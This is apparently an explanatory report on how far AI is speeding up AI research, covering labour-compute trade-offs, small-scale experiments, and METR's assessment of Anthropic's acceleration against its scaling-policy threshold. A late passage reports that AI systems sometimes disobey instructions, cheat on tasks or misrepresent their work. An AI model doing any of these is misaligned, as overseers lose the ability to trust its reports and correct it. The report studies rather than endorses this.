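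A more serious objection is that companies have already adjusted their spending so that money spent on staff and money spent on chips bring about the same return. From that starting point, a large cut in labour does much more harm than a large increase does good, just as a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat, while one with a hundred times the usual water harvests little more. The formula shows this asymmetry, as does Amdahl's law. If labour is simply the number of staff multiplied by their working time, SlowCorp has 250 times less than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. At a ρ of −0.2, SlowCorp would be about 33 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp only about 12 times faster. At −0.4, the figures are 57 times slower and 5 times faster. Someone who believes in a low ceiling should therefore expect SlowCorp to fail badly, and the thought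 experiment does not show that their view is contradictory.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply that compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold without reaching a point where labour or chips stopped mattering. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are only as good as the median human one. These aliens could wrongly conclude from the same argument about balanced spending that faster minds would not help them. People should not trust the argument either, unless they have an independent reason to think their own speed is special.

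People do seem to have such a reason. The aliens would have more chips than they could write experiments for, so their researchers would not ask for more, whereas human researchers constantly do. This is evidence that compute already limits their work. It is not conclusive, because even the aliens could use extra chips to search automatically through thousands of model designs.

Another critic pointed out that the thought experiment gives SlowCorp about 625,000 chips per employee for a week, in an industry whose methods are all designed for far fewer. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its tests and learned to train large models in a day, so it would not fall so far behind. If so, part of SlowCorp's loss comes from the sudden change rather than slow thinking, and the loss is weaker evidence of how much AutomatedCorp would gain. AutomatedCorp would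 also start with methods that did not suit it, but would have 50 years of working time to change them.

Even if Greenblatt and Lifland are right, software progress would speed up only about 20 times. The AI researchers they consider are only as good as the best human researchers, so their argument does not cover later, better systems.

### How to measure it

The direct test is to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, give them the same problem, and compare their progress. If ρ is zero, extra labour improves the results by the same percentage whether the team has many chips or few. If ρ is negative, extra labour helps less when the team has few chips. Cunningham and colleagues include such a trial in a list of data they would like AI companies to produce, and note that it would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents instead of human staff to reduce the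 cost. A survey would be cheaper still, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The survey would probably fail, because the effect of a small change in labour is nearly the same for different values of ρ. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises the pace by 41% if ρ is zero, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 38% if it is −0.4. No manager can guess that precisely, yet the maximum speed-up from adding labour is unlimited if ρ is zero and less than sixfold if it is −0.4. With a hundred times the labour, the same three values give speed-ups of 10, 6 and 4, differences large enough to detect in a trial. Only AI agents could supply that much labour, so a good test has become possible only recently. It would measure how well today's agents replace compute, which may differ from how well expert researchers would.

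The closest existing experiment is METR (2026), published in July, which tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train in the shortest time. The record METR started from was under 90 seconds. METR ran six long attempts and gave the agents constant access to four machines with H100 chips. The apparent improvements that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but people were better value once spending passed a point no higher than about $3,000.

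Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. METR attributes this high share partly to its own set-up, in which agents with free access to chips ran more experiments than they needed, so the figure may overstate how heavily AI research depends on compute when thinking is cheap. METR did not vary the agents' thinking and their chips separately, so the results do not give a value for σ. Repeating the test with separate random limits on each agent's tokens and chip-hours would give one for this task. That value would be a weaker guide to research on leading models, where the size of the largest training runs may matter, because a full NanoGPT run takes under two minutes.

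Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still listed such a trial as data to be gathered, and nobody appears to have published one since. The theoretical work is also incomplete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a modelling paper published in October 2026, notes that experiment compute "could be a strong complement" to research labour but leaves a full account of its role to future research.

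AI companies already hold some of the relevant data. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company is therefore moving chips from other research uses to AI labour, but outsiders cannot tell how many without knowing the starting share. If OpenAI published the share each month, along with its rate of software progress, researchers could estimate how much progress each transfer produces.

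## Can important ideas be found with few experiments?

A fixed stock of chips limits research only to the extent that research needs experiments. If a researcher could work out the next important idea from existing results and confirm it with a few small runs, thinking a hundred times faster might speed up progress nearly as much. Steven Byrnes expects the decisive ideas about AI to be found this way. Thane Ruthenis expects companies to keep learning what works from large runs. The answer depends heavily on how well tests on small models predict what happens in large ones.

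### Why a small test can mislead

Researchers seldom try a new method on a full-size model first. They train several small models of increasing size and record each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The loss usually follows a smooth curve:

loss = floor + k × compute^(−α)

The floor is the loss that no amount of training removes, k sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute increases. Researchers fit the curve to the small runs and extend it to the size they care about.

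Small differences in a scaling law's exponent, α, matter greatly in long extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 and cite another study that found 0.154 with different data. Halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute at 0.093, and about 90 times as much at 0.154.

The ranking of two methods with different exponents can also reverse as compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method has an exponent of 0.09 and a new one 0.12. The new method's advantage then grows with the fourth root of compute. If it needs twice as much compute as the old one in a small test, it breaks even at 16 times that scale and needs only a fifth as much at 10,000 times. A researcher who ran only the small test would have rejected it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such algorithms may exist and that a shortage of compute could keep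 researchers from finding them.

One famous extrapolation did go wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used fairly small runs to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training text, and they gave too little to the text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a recipe called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested, but that Chinchilla's advantage grows with scale, reaching a factor of 3.7 in compute at the scale of 2023's models.

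Chan and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs. That is reasonable, because a few-fold error is modest when extrapolating so far. Part of the error came from mistakes in method, such as leaving some of the model's parameters out of the count, which a more careful researcher could have caught without larger runs. Still, the error went uncorrected for two years in a field with many capable researchers.

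### The case for big experiments

Ruthenis relies on a remark he attributes to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that 95% of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that running many experiments helps much less. According to Ruthenis, a company advances by picking the right trick and applying it to a big enough model, and a wrong pick can waste a training run that costs millions of dollars.

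He gives several reasons why small tests are a poor guide. Some tricks fix a weakness that larger models don't have, and others need abilities that small models lack. For example, the training behind OpenAI's reasoning models rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and a model as weak as GPT-2 would almost never reach one, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. A trick that works at scale must also be compatible with the rest of the final system. One trick may need data in a form that can't be used with another trick that makes the chips run faster.

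Gundlach and colleagues have evidence on this last point from testing a set of improvements separately and then together. If the separate gains had multiplied, training would have become 21.7 times more efficient, but the combination made it only 7.9 times more efficient.

Another commenter challenged the argument by noting that the remark dates from 2017 and asking whether Sutskever still believed it. Nobody in the discussion knew. Companies have enlarged their training runs enormously since then, as one would expect if he was right. But the first transformer also dates from 2017, so he made the remark before anyone had experience with today's language models.

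Another commenter pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model for about $5.6 million and whose chief executive says that most of the cost comes from research talent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3 needed about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1, a comparable or weaker model, needed about 31 million on better chips. This shows that good ideas can save a great deal of compute in training. But the $5.6 million covers a single run, so we learn little from it about how much compute DeepSeek spent finding those ideas. The paper also quotes the chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

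A third reply challenged the premise, recalling studies that ran old algorithms at today's scale and today's algorithms at the old scale, and found that the newer ones did better in both cases. Ruthenis then narrowed his claim, writing that a trick may help at every scale, but a few tricks help far more as models grow, and a small test can't show which ones.

Gundlach and colleagues' results support the narrower claim. The changes to the transformer since 2017, which they tested as a group, gave roughly the same gain at every size, so researchers could have judged them with small experiments. Two changes became more valuable with scale, the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer and the move to Chinchilla scaling. By their reconstruction, these two account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure is extrapolated from models with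 at most 29 million parameters, but it suggests that researchers can judge most tricks correctly with small tests while underestimating the few that matter most.

One participant in the discussion, with a background in neuroscience, argued that published research is full of neglected ideas, far from the companies' usual work, that nobody has tried on modern hardware. Testing them at small scale takes many hours of researchers' time but little compute, so cheap AI labour would suit it well. Ruthenis agreed that the big advances probably lie outside current lines of research. He doubted that weak AI researchers could make them, because when an unfamiliar design fails, somebody has to judge whether it has a bug or is a bad idea. An AI system with that judgment would meet his objection, so the two disagree mainly about when such a system will exist.

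### What past discoveries cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute earlier discoveries took. He listed 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, he went back to the original paper, added up the compute for every model the researchers trained, and recorded the power of the hardware they had.

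About half of the 36 improvements would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on no more than eight H100 chips. Nine took almost no compute because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and can be checked without a full training run, although some of them need many chips at once.

The compute needed can be tiny by today's standards. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could repeat in about 11 hours at the rate Barnett gives for the chip. Even at a third of that rate, the 1.1 million H100s that Epoch AI credited to OpenAI in 2025 could run some 800,000 projects of that size in a day. This is an illustration, but it shows that a leading company has plenty of compute for experiments as small as the transformer's.

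Such projects are getting bigger, though. Leaving out the nine that took almost no compute, Barnett found that the compute used to develop a new improvement grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that growth continues, a typical project will take about 10^24 operations in 2028, and the same stock of chips could then run only about 30 such projects a day.

Whitfill and Wu's results depended on whether useful experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs. Barnett's trend suggests they don't. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At those two rates, the compute used for a typical discovery, as a share of the compute used to train a notable model, would fall by about 90% in five years.

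However, this evidence is biased towards discoveries that needed little compute, for reasons that Barnett mostly acknowledges. He counted only published experiments, and so missed the failures. He also left out later work by others to check that an idea worked at scale, and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI. Ideas that look useless in small tests would seldom get into his catalogue, because they would rarely be published.

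His count also treats every improvement as equally important. Sanderson and colleagues estimated the gain from each of seven well-known advances as how many times more compute the older method would need for the same result. They called an advance "compute-dependent" if most of its benefit appears at large scale. They then tested five of the seven by training small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

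| Advance | What it does | Kind | Estimated gain | Measured at 50 million parameters | Measured at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates all the words in a text to one another at once | Compute-dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each token | Compute-dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Lets each token look back at only some earlier ones | Compute-dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
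| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model writes | Compute-dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Tell the model how far apart words are | Compute-independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Compute-independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Arranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory | Compute-independent | 1, but 2–4 times faster in practice | 1.06 | 1.00 |

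The three advances with the largest estimated gains are all compute-dependent. In the experiments, sparse attention and multi-query attention made the smaller model worse but left the larger one about as good as before, as the theory predicts. The gains of the "compute-independent" advances shrank from the smaller model to the larger, which the theory does not predict. This is weak evidence, because Sanderson and colleagues tested only two sizes and stopped each run after 50,000 steps, though fully training the larger model takes about 600,000.

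The transformer accounts for more of the gain than any other advance, yet its inventors needed only eight chips to discover it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 compute levels it was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM, so its inventors could see that it was better without knowing how much better it would become. Sanderson and colleagues note that researchers may find a compute-dependent idea in small experiments even if its main benefits come later. The record is therefore encouraging for researchers with few chips, as long as the next big idea is also visibly better from the start.

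### Thirty person-years

Byrnes makes a much stronger claim in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes that language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will eventually discover a different kind of AI, which learns more as the brain does. Once this new kind of AI does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, he expects it to need only about 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

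Byrnes argues mainly from the human brain, whose design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people with that same design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a learning method that can pick up any skill by itself. People don't need a research project to adapt their brains to flying a new kind of drone, and he expects that an AI with such a core wouldn't need one either.

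He also thinks that most of the research comes before anyone notices the new kind of AI. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, and they improve slowly past that point because there is nothing better to imitate. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's developers needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person but very little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes argues that anything able to stop a brain-like AI short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming useful.

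The obvious objection is that, with billions of dollars at stake, somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare. He replies that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, and that many mathematical proofs took great effort to find but look elegant afterwards.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's writing on takeoff raises a subtler objection. If speed, size and copying give an AI large advantages, developers will use them to make up for its other weaknesses before it reaches human level. The AI would then become useful earlier and improve more gradually. Byrnes answers that gradual progress needs a lasting bottleneck, one that lets an AI do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort. He can't think of one, but that argument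 rests on what he can imagine, and language models have had such a bottleneck in their need for data and compute. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that this need is specific to language models and would not carry over.

If Byrnes is right, takeoff would be sharp even without a hundredfold speed-up. Thirty researchers working at ordinary human speed would finish 30 person-years of work in a year, and 300 would finish it in about five weeks if they never got in one another's way. Byrnes expects the passage from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take two years at most, and he does not rule out a single training run that covers all of it. AI systems that speed up research would shorten only the last part of this period.

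But Byrnes's estimate starts only after the breakthrough, so it does not show that people can find the idea with few experiments. He says that decades of work and billions of dollars have not revealed how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns. The brain is proof that an efficient method exists, but not that a small team could find it quickly, and evolution reached it through an enormous number of trials. Byrnes guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, and that range mostly reflects how long the search might last.

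Byrnes's estimate of compute is the least supported part of his argument. He believes that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level AI from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. He bases this on his view of what the brain calculates, which he does not defend in the essay. If his estimate is a million times too low, researchers would need large clusters and Ruthenis's objections would apply.

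Faster AI thinking could shorten the search if the missing insight can come from reasoning about existing papers. Byrnes does not expect language models to manage this. He compares them to useful research tools such as Google and the programming library PyTorch. That comparison is harder to defend now that AI systems write most of the code at leading companies and have produced original proofs, but neither achievement shows that they can invent a new kind of learning.

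### Predicting results instead of running experiments

An AI that could predict which ideas will work would need fewer experiments, whatever kind of idea it was looking for. Aschenbrenner hoped that automated researchers would learn to do this, and people have begun to measure how well current models can.

The first studies asked a model to choose between two ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether models could do this better than human experts, and included 35 unpublished ideas that the models could not have read about. Chan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models can do better in some situations. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained small models to pick the winner, using 11,488 pairs of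 ideas they assembled from 724 public leaderboards.

A change can improve a result by too little to matter. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict the size of the effect. Three models proposed and made 288 changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds. Those three models and two others then predicted the score after each change. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.49). Accuracy varied widely by competition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an R² of 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

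Bansal and colleagues note that if the effects of ideas follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks first delivers on average a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea available. For Opus 5.5, that fraction is 70%. As an illustration of their formula, at 70% an AI that thinks up 100 ideas and tests only the one it ranks first would gain about as much as one that tests 16 ideas chosen at random. If it thinks up 10,000 ideas, its single test would gain about as much as testing 170 random ones.

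The real saving is less than a hundredfold, because human researchers don't choose at random either. Increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 10,000 also raises the value of the one experiment by only about 54%, because ideas far better than the rest are very rare on a bell curve. More thinking would help more if a few ideas were worth vastly more than all the others, as one of the researchers interviewed in 2024 believed. But current models are worst at judging those ideas. All five underestimated large effects, and even Opus 5.5 predicted only about 60% of their true size.

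Extra reasoning improved the predictions somewhat, raising Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. Past results helped much more than extra reasoning in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 2,653 real experiments, which had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 chips, and asked models to rank new experiments by how much they would help. A score of 1 meant a perfect order and 0 meant no better than chance. On one set of pretraining experiments, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its score from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it records of earlier experiments while keeping the lowest setting raised the score to 0.89.

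Records from other projects helped too, though less. Across five pretraining projects, using records from the other four for each project raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.73. In a simulated research programme where the AI could run 24 experiments, the best improvement it found was 11.6% larger with records from other projects and 15.8% larger with records from the same project.

These results support a position between those of Byrnes and Ruthenis. Models can learn from one set of experiments which others are worth running, so a company can get more out of its chips. But the models learned more from the experiments than from extra reasoning, so reasoning alone did not replace experiments. The collection also used little compute by company standards, since OpenAI's 2025 stock of chips could have run all of it in about ten minutes.

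Neither team tested the step that Ruthenis considers decisive. Wang and colleagues used pretraining experiments on models of about 100 to 190 million parameters, and Sanderson and colleagues found that sparse attention was harmful at 50 million parameters but neutral at 110 million. An AI that learns from small models may therefore learn rules that hold only for small models. To predict what will work in a leading model, it would probably need records of which ideas kept working at full scale and which did not, and most of those records belong to the few companies that train such models.

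## How much faster is AI research going now because of AI?

In October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. METR reached this conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November. Its estimate measures progress, meaning how quickly the models get better. Most figures that AI companies publish describe tasks or labour instead, and they are much larger. For example, one of Anthropic's models made a piece of training code run 52 times faster, and staff who use the company's best internal model say it makes them about twelve times as productive.

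### Two years of progress in one

A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. As Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

The main figure comes from the test scores. Anthropic combines many tests into one index, its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The later period included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The size of the acceleration depends on the comparison, as figures from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and from Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, show. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds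 its own successor.)

| Comparison | Estimated acceleration | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
| Different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 to 3 | Rodriguez |

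The drop to 1.4 suggests that part of the doubling may be specific to Anthropic. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, so the scores are a weaker guide to progress on work that doesn't.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, AI has made progress about 1.7 times faster, since 80% of the gain from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the figure is about 1.3.

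These figures include hardware progress. As an illustration, suppose that the index follows effective compute, that hardware normally supplies half of progress, and that hardware is still improving at its old pace. An overall pace of 1.9 times the old one then means that software is improving 2.8 times as fast as before (½ × 2.8 + ½ × 1 = 1.9), and AI's share of the gain corresponds to software improving about 2.4 times as fast.

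In his slower scenario, Aschenbrenner forecast that flawed AI engineers would make AI research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026–27. By METR's estimate, the first stage of his forecast has arrived on time, at least at one company. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

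Public evidence had given them little reason to expect more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, which combines 37 benchmarks. He concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Based on released models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but the unreleased models make that much harder to argue.

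The evidence that AI is the cause is harder to check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR writes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so the 80% depends heavily on METR's judgement. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

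### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold for the pace of research has two conditions. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development.

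Anthropic's position has shifted within a few months. In July, it wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and was below the threshold for acceleration. In its August risk report, Anthropic again placed its models below that threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic then estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

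Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold. Her reading is reasonable given the policy's wording, because an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is indistinguishable from 2, and METR considers AI the main cause. The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, also makes the threshold harder to reach, because Epoch AI dates a faster trend in AI progress from early 2024. If the policy required AI's contribution alone to double the pace, the central estimate of 1.7 would fall short.

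### Most of the code, a quarter of the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude, so it misses some. The figure is a share of one task, writing code, and doesn't measure speed. A company could reach 80% without getting any faster if people spent as long checking the code as they once spent writing it.

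In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, and Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

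By autumn, staff using the best internal model told METR in informal polls and interviews that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such answers are weak evidence. METR's earlier research found that people give poorly calibrated answers to questions like these. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

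Even a real twelvefold gain in labour might only double the pace of AI progress. In the formula for trading labour against compute, with equal weights and a ρ between −0.4 and 0, twelve times the labour makes software progress 2.6 to 3.5 times faster. If software accounts for half of progress, and hardware supplies the other half at its old pace, AI as a whole improves 1.8 to 2.2 times faster. With the March figure of four times the output, it improves about 1.4 to 1.5 times faster. These results are only illustrative, and the labour gains are too small to show which ρ is right.

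In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research work Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no person involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction at level 3. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

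To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in its finest tier. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The result would be too high if Claude overrated its own contribution, and might be too high if Claude relied on work records in which agents document their work more fully than people do.

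The index measures who does the work, not how much time Claude saves. If the 26% took people no time and everything else stayed the same, the work would go 1.35 times faster. Collaboration on the other tasks would increase that speedup, while time spent supervising Claude would reduce it.

### How a fiftyfold gain fits a twofold one

For each new model, Anthropic runs a test with a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude must make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, lists the average results:

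| Model | Date | Speed-up over the starting code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, so the test shows that Claude has overtaken people at this kind of work. The 52-fold figure measures how much faster the program runs, not how much faster Claude works than a person. Anthropic warns that the figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is and that real training would not speed up by that much.

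Suppose AI made coding 50 times faster in a project that takes 20 weeks, with ten weeks spent writing and improving code and ten spent choosing the idea, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. The coding would shrink to one working day, but the rest would still take ten weeks, so the whole project would go about 1.96 times faster. If coding had taken only four of the 20 weeks, the project would go about 1.24 times faster. This is Amdahl's law again, and Anthropic already sees its effects. Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, and staff have far more ideas and new tools than the company has capacity to pursue.

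Claude's judgement has improved less than its coding. Anthropic chose 129 moments in research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude that could see how the session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

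Claude does better when people have defined the goal. In April, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between a strong model supervised only by the weak one and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

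### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6 in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", its term for a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled person several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The announcement gives evidence about labour and tasks. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its research staff put in. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. If an agent-hour were worth a researcher-hour, total labour would be 4.1 times what the staff supply alone, but agents can run for hours on work of little value. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not of how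 many researchers they can replace.

Researchers also each ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company cautions that its stock of chips has grown a lot over the same period, so AI agents may account for only part of the increase.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI could count only tasks with a clear outcome, which probably left out much of the open-ended work. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

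Unlike METR, OpenAI gives no estimate of how much faster its models are improving. It expects the overall pace to grow more slowly than its figures for agents because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Both points are consistent with heavy use of agents, since a company can give much of its routine work to a system that has stopped improving on hard tasks.

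### Checks from outside the companies

Chan and colleagues point out that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. The systems also fail to finish some tasks, so people have to step in. Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable example, in which an automated system thought of an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than a conference's main programme, so this does not show that the system could match a leading company's researchers.

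AI models that score well on tests do not always make people more productive at work, as Chan and colleagues note. AI companies may gain more from AI than other firms, because their staff know the models well and can quickly test whether a change helps. But extra code speeds up research only if it leads to better models, so an eightfold rise in merged code could speed up research by much less than eightfold.

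*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an earlier study in which AI slowed developers down in some cases. Workshop participants from AI companies confirmed that their colleagues use AI heavily. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. This doesn't show how much faster his work goes overall, because research also includes tasks that people wouldn't choose to give to a model.

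### Reasons the speed-up could be larger

METR's comparison may understate AI's contribution, because AI was already helping before October 2025. Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, and output per engineer had begun to climb. If AI was already speeding up progress by 10% in the earlier period, a further 1.7-fold speedup would bring the progress multiplier to about 1.9.

A model's test scores reflect research that its developers finished before or during its training, so the best tools of autumn 2026 will show their full effect only in later models. METR found that AI's contribution has grown over the past year. If the overall pace had also risen steadily from its old level, an average of 1.9 times the old pace would mean about 2.8 times by October. However, the scores look more like a line that suddenly became steeper than one that keeps curving upwards, and a few models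 are weak evidence for choosing between the two.

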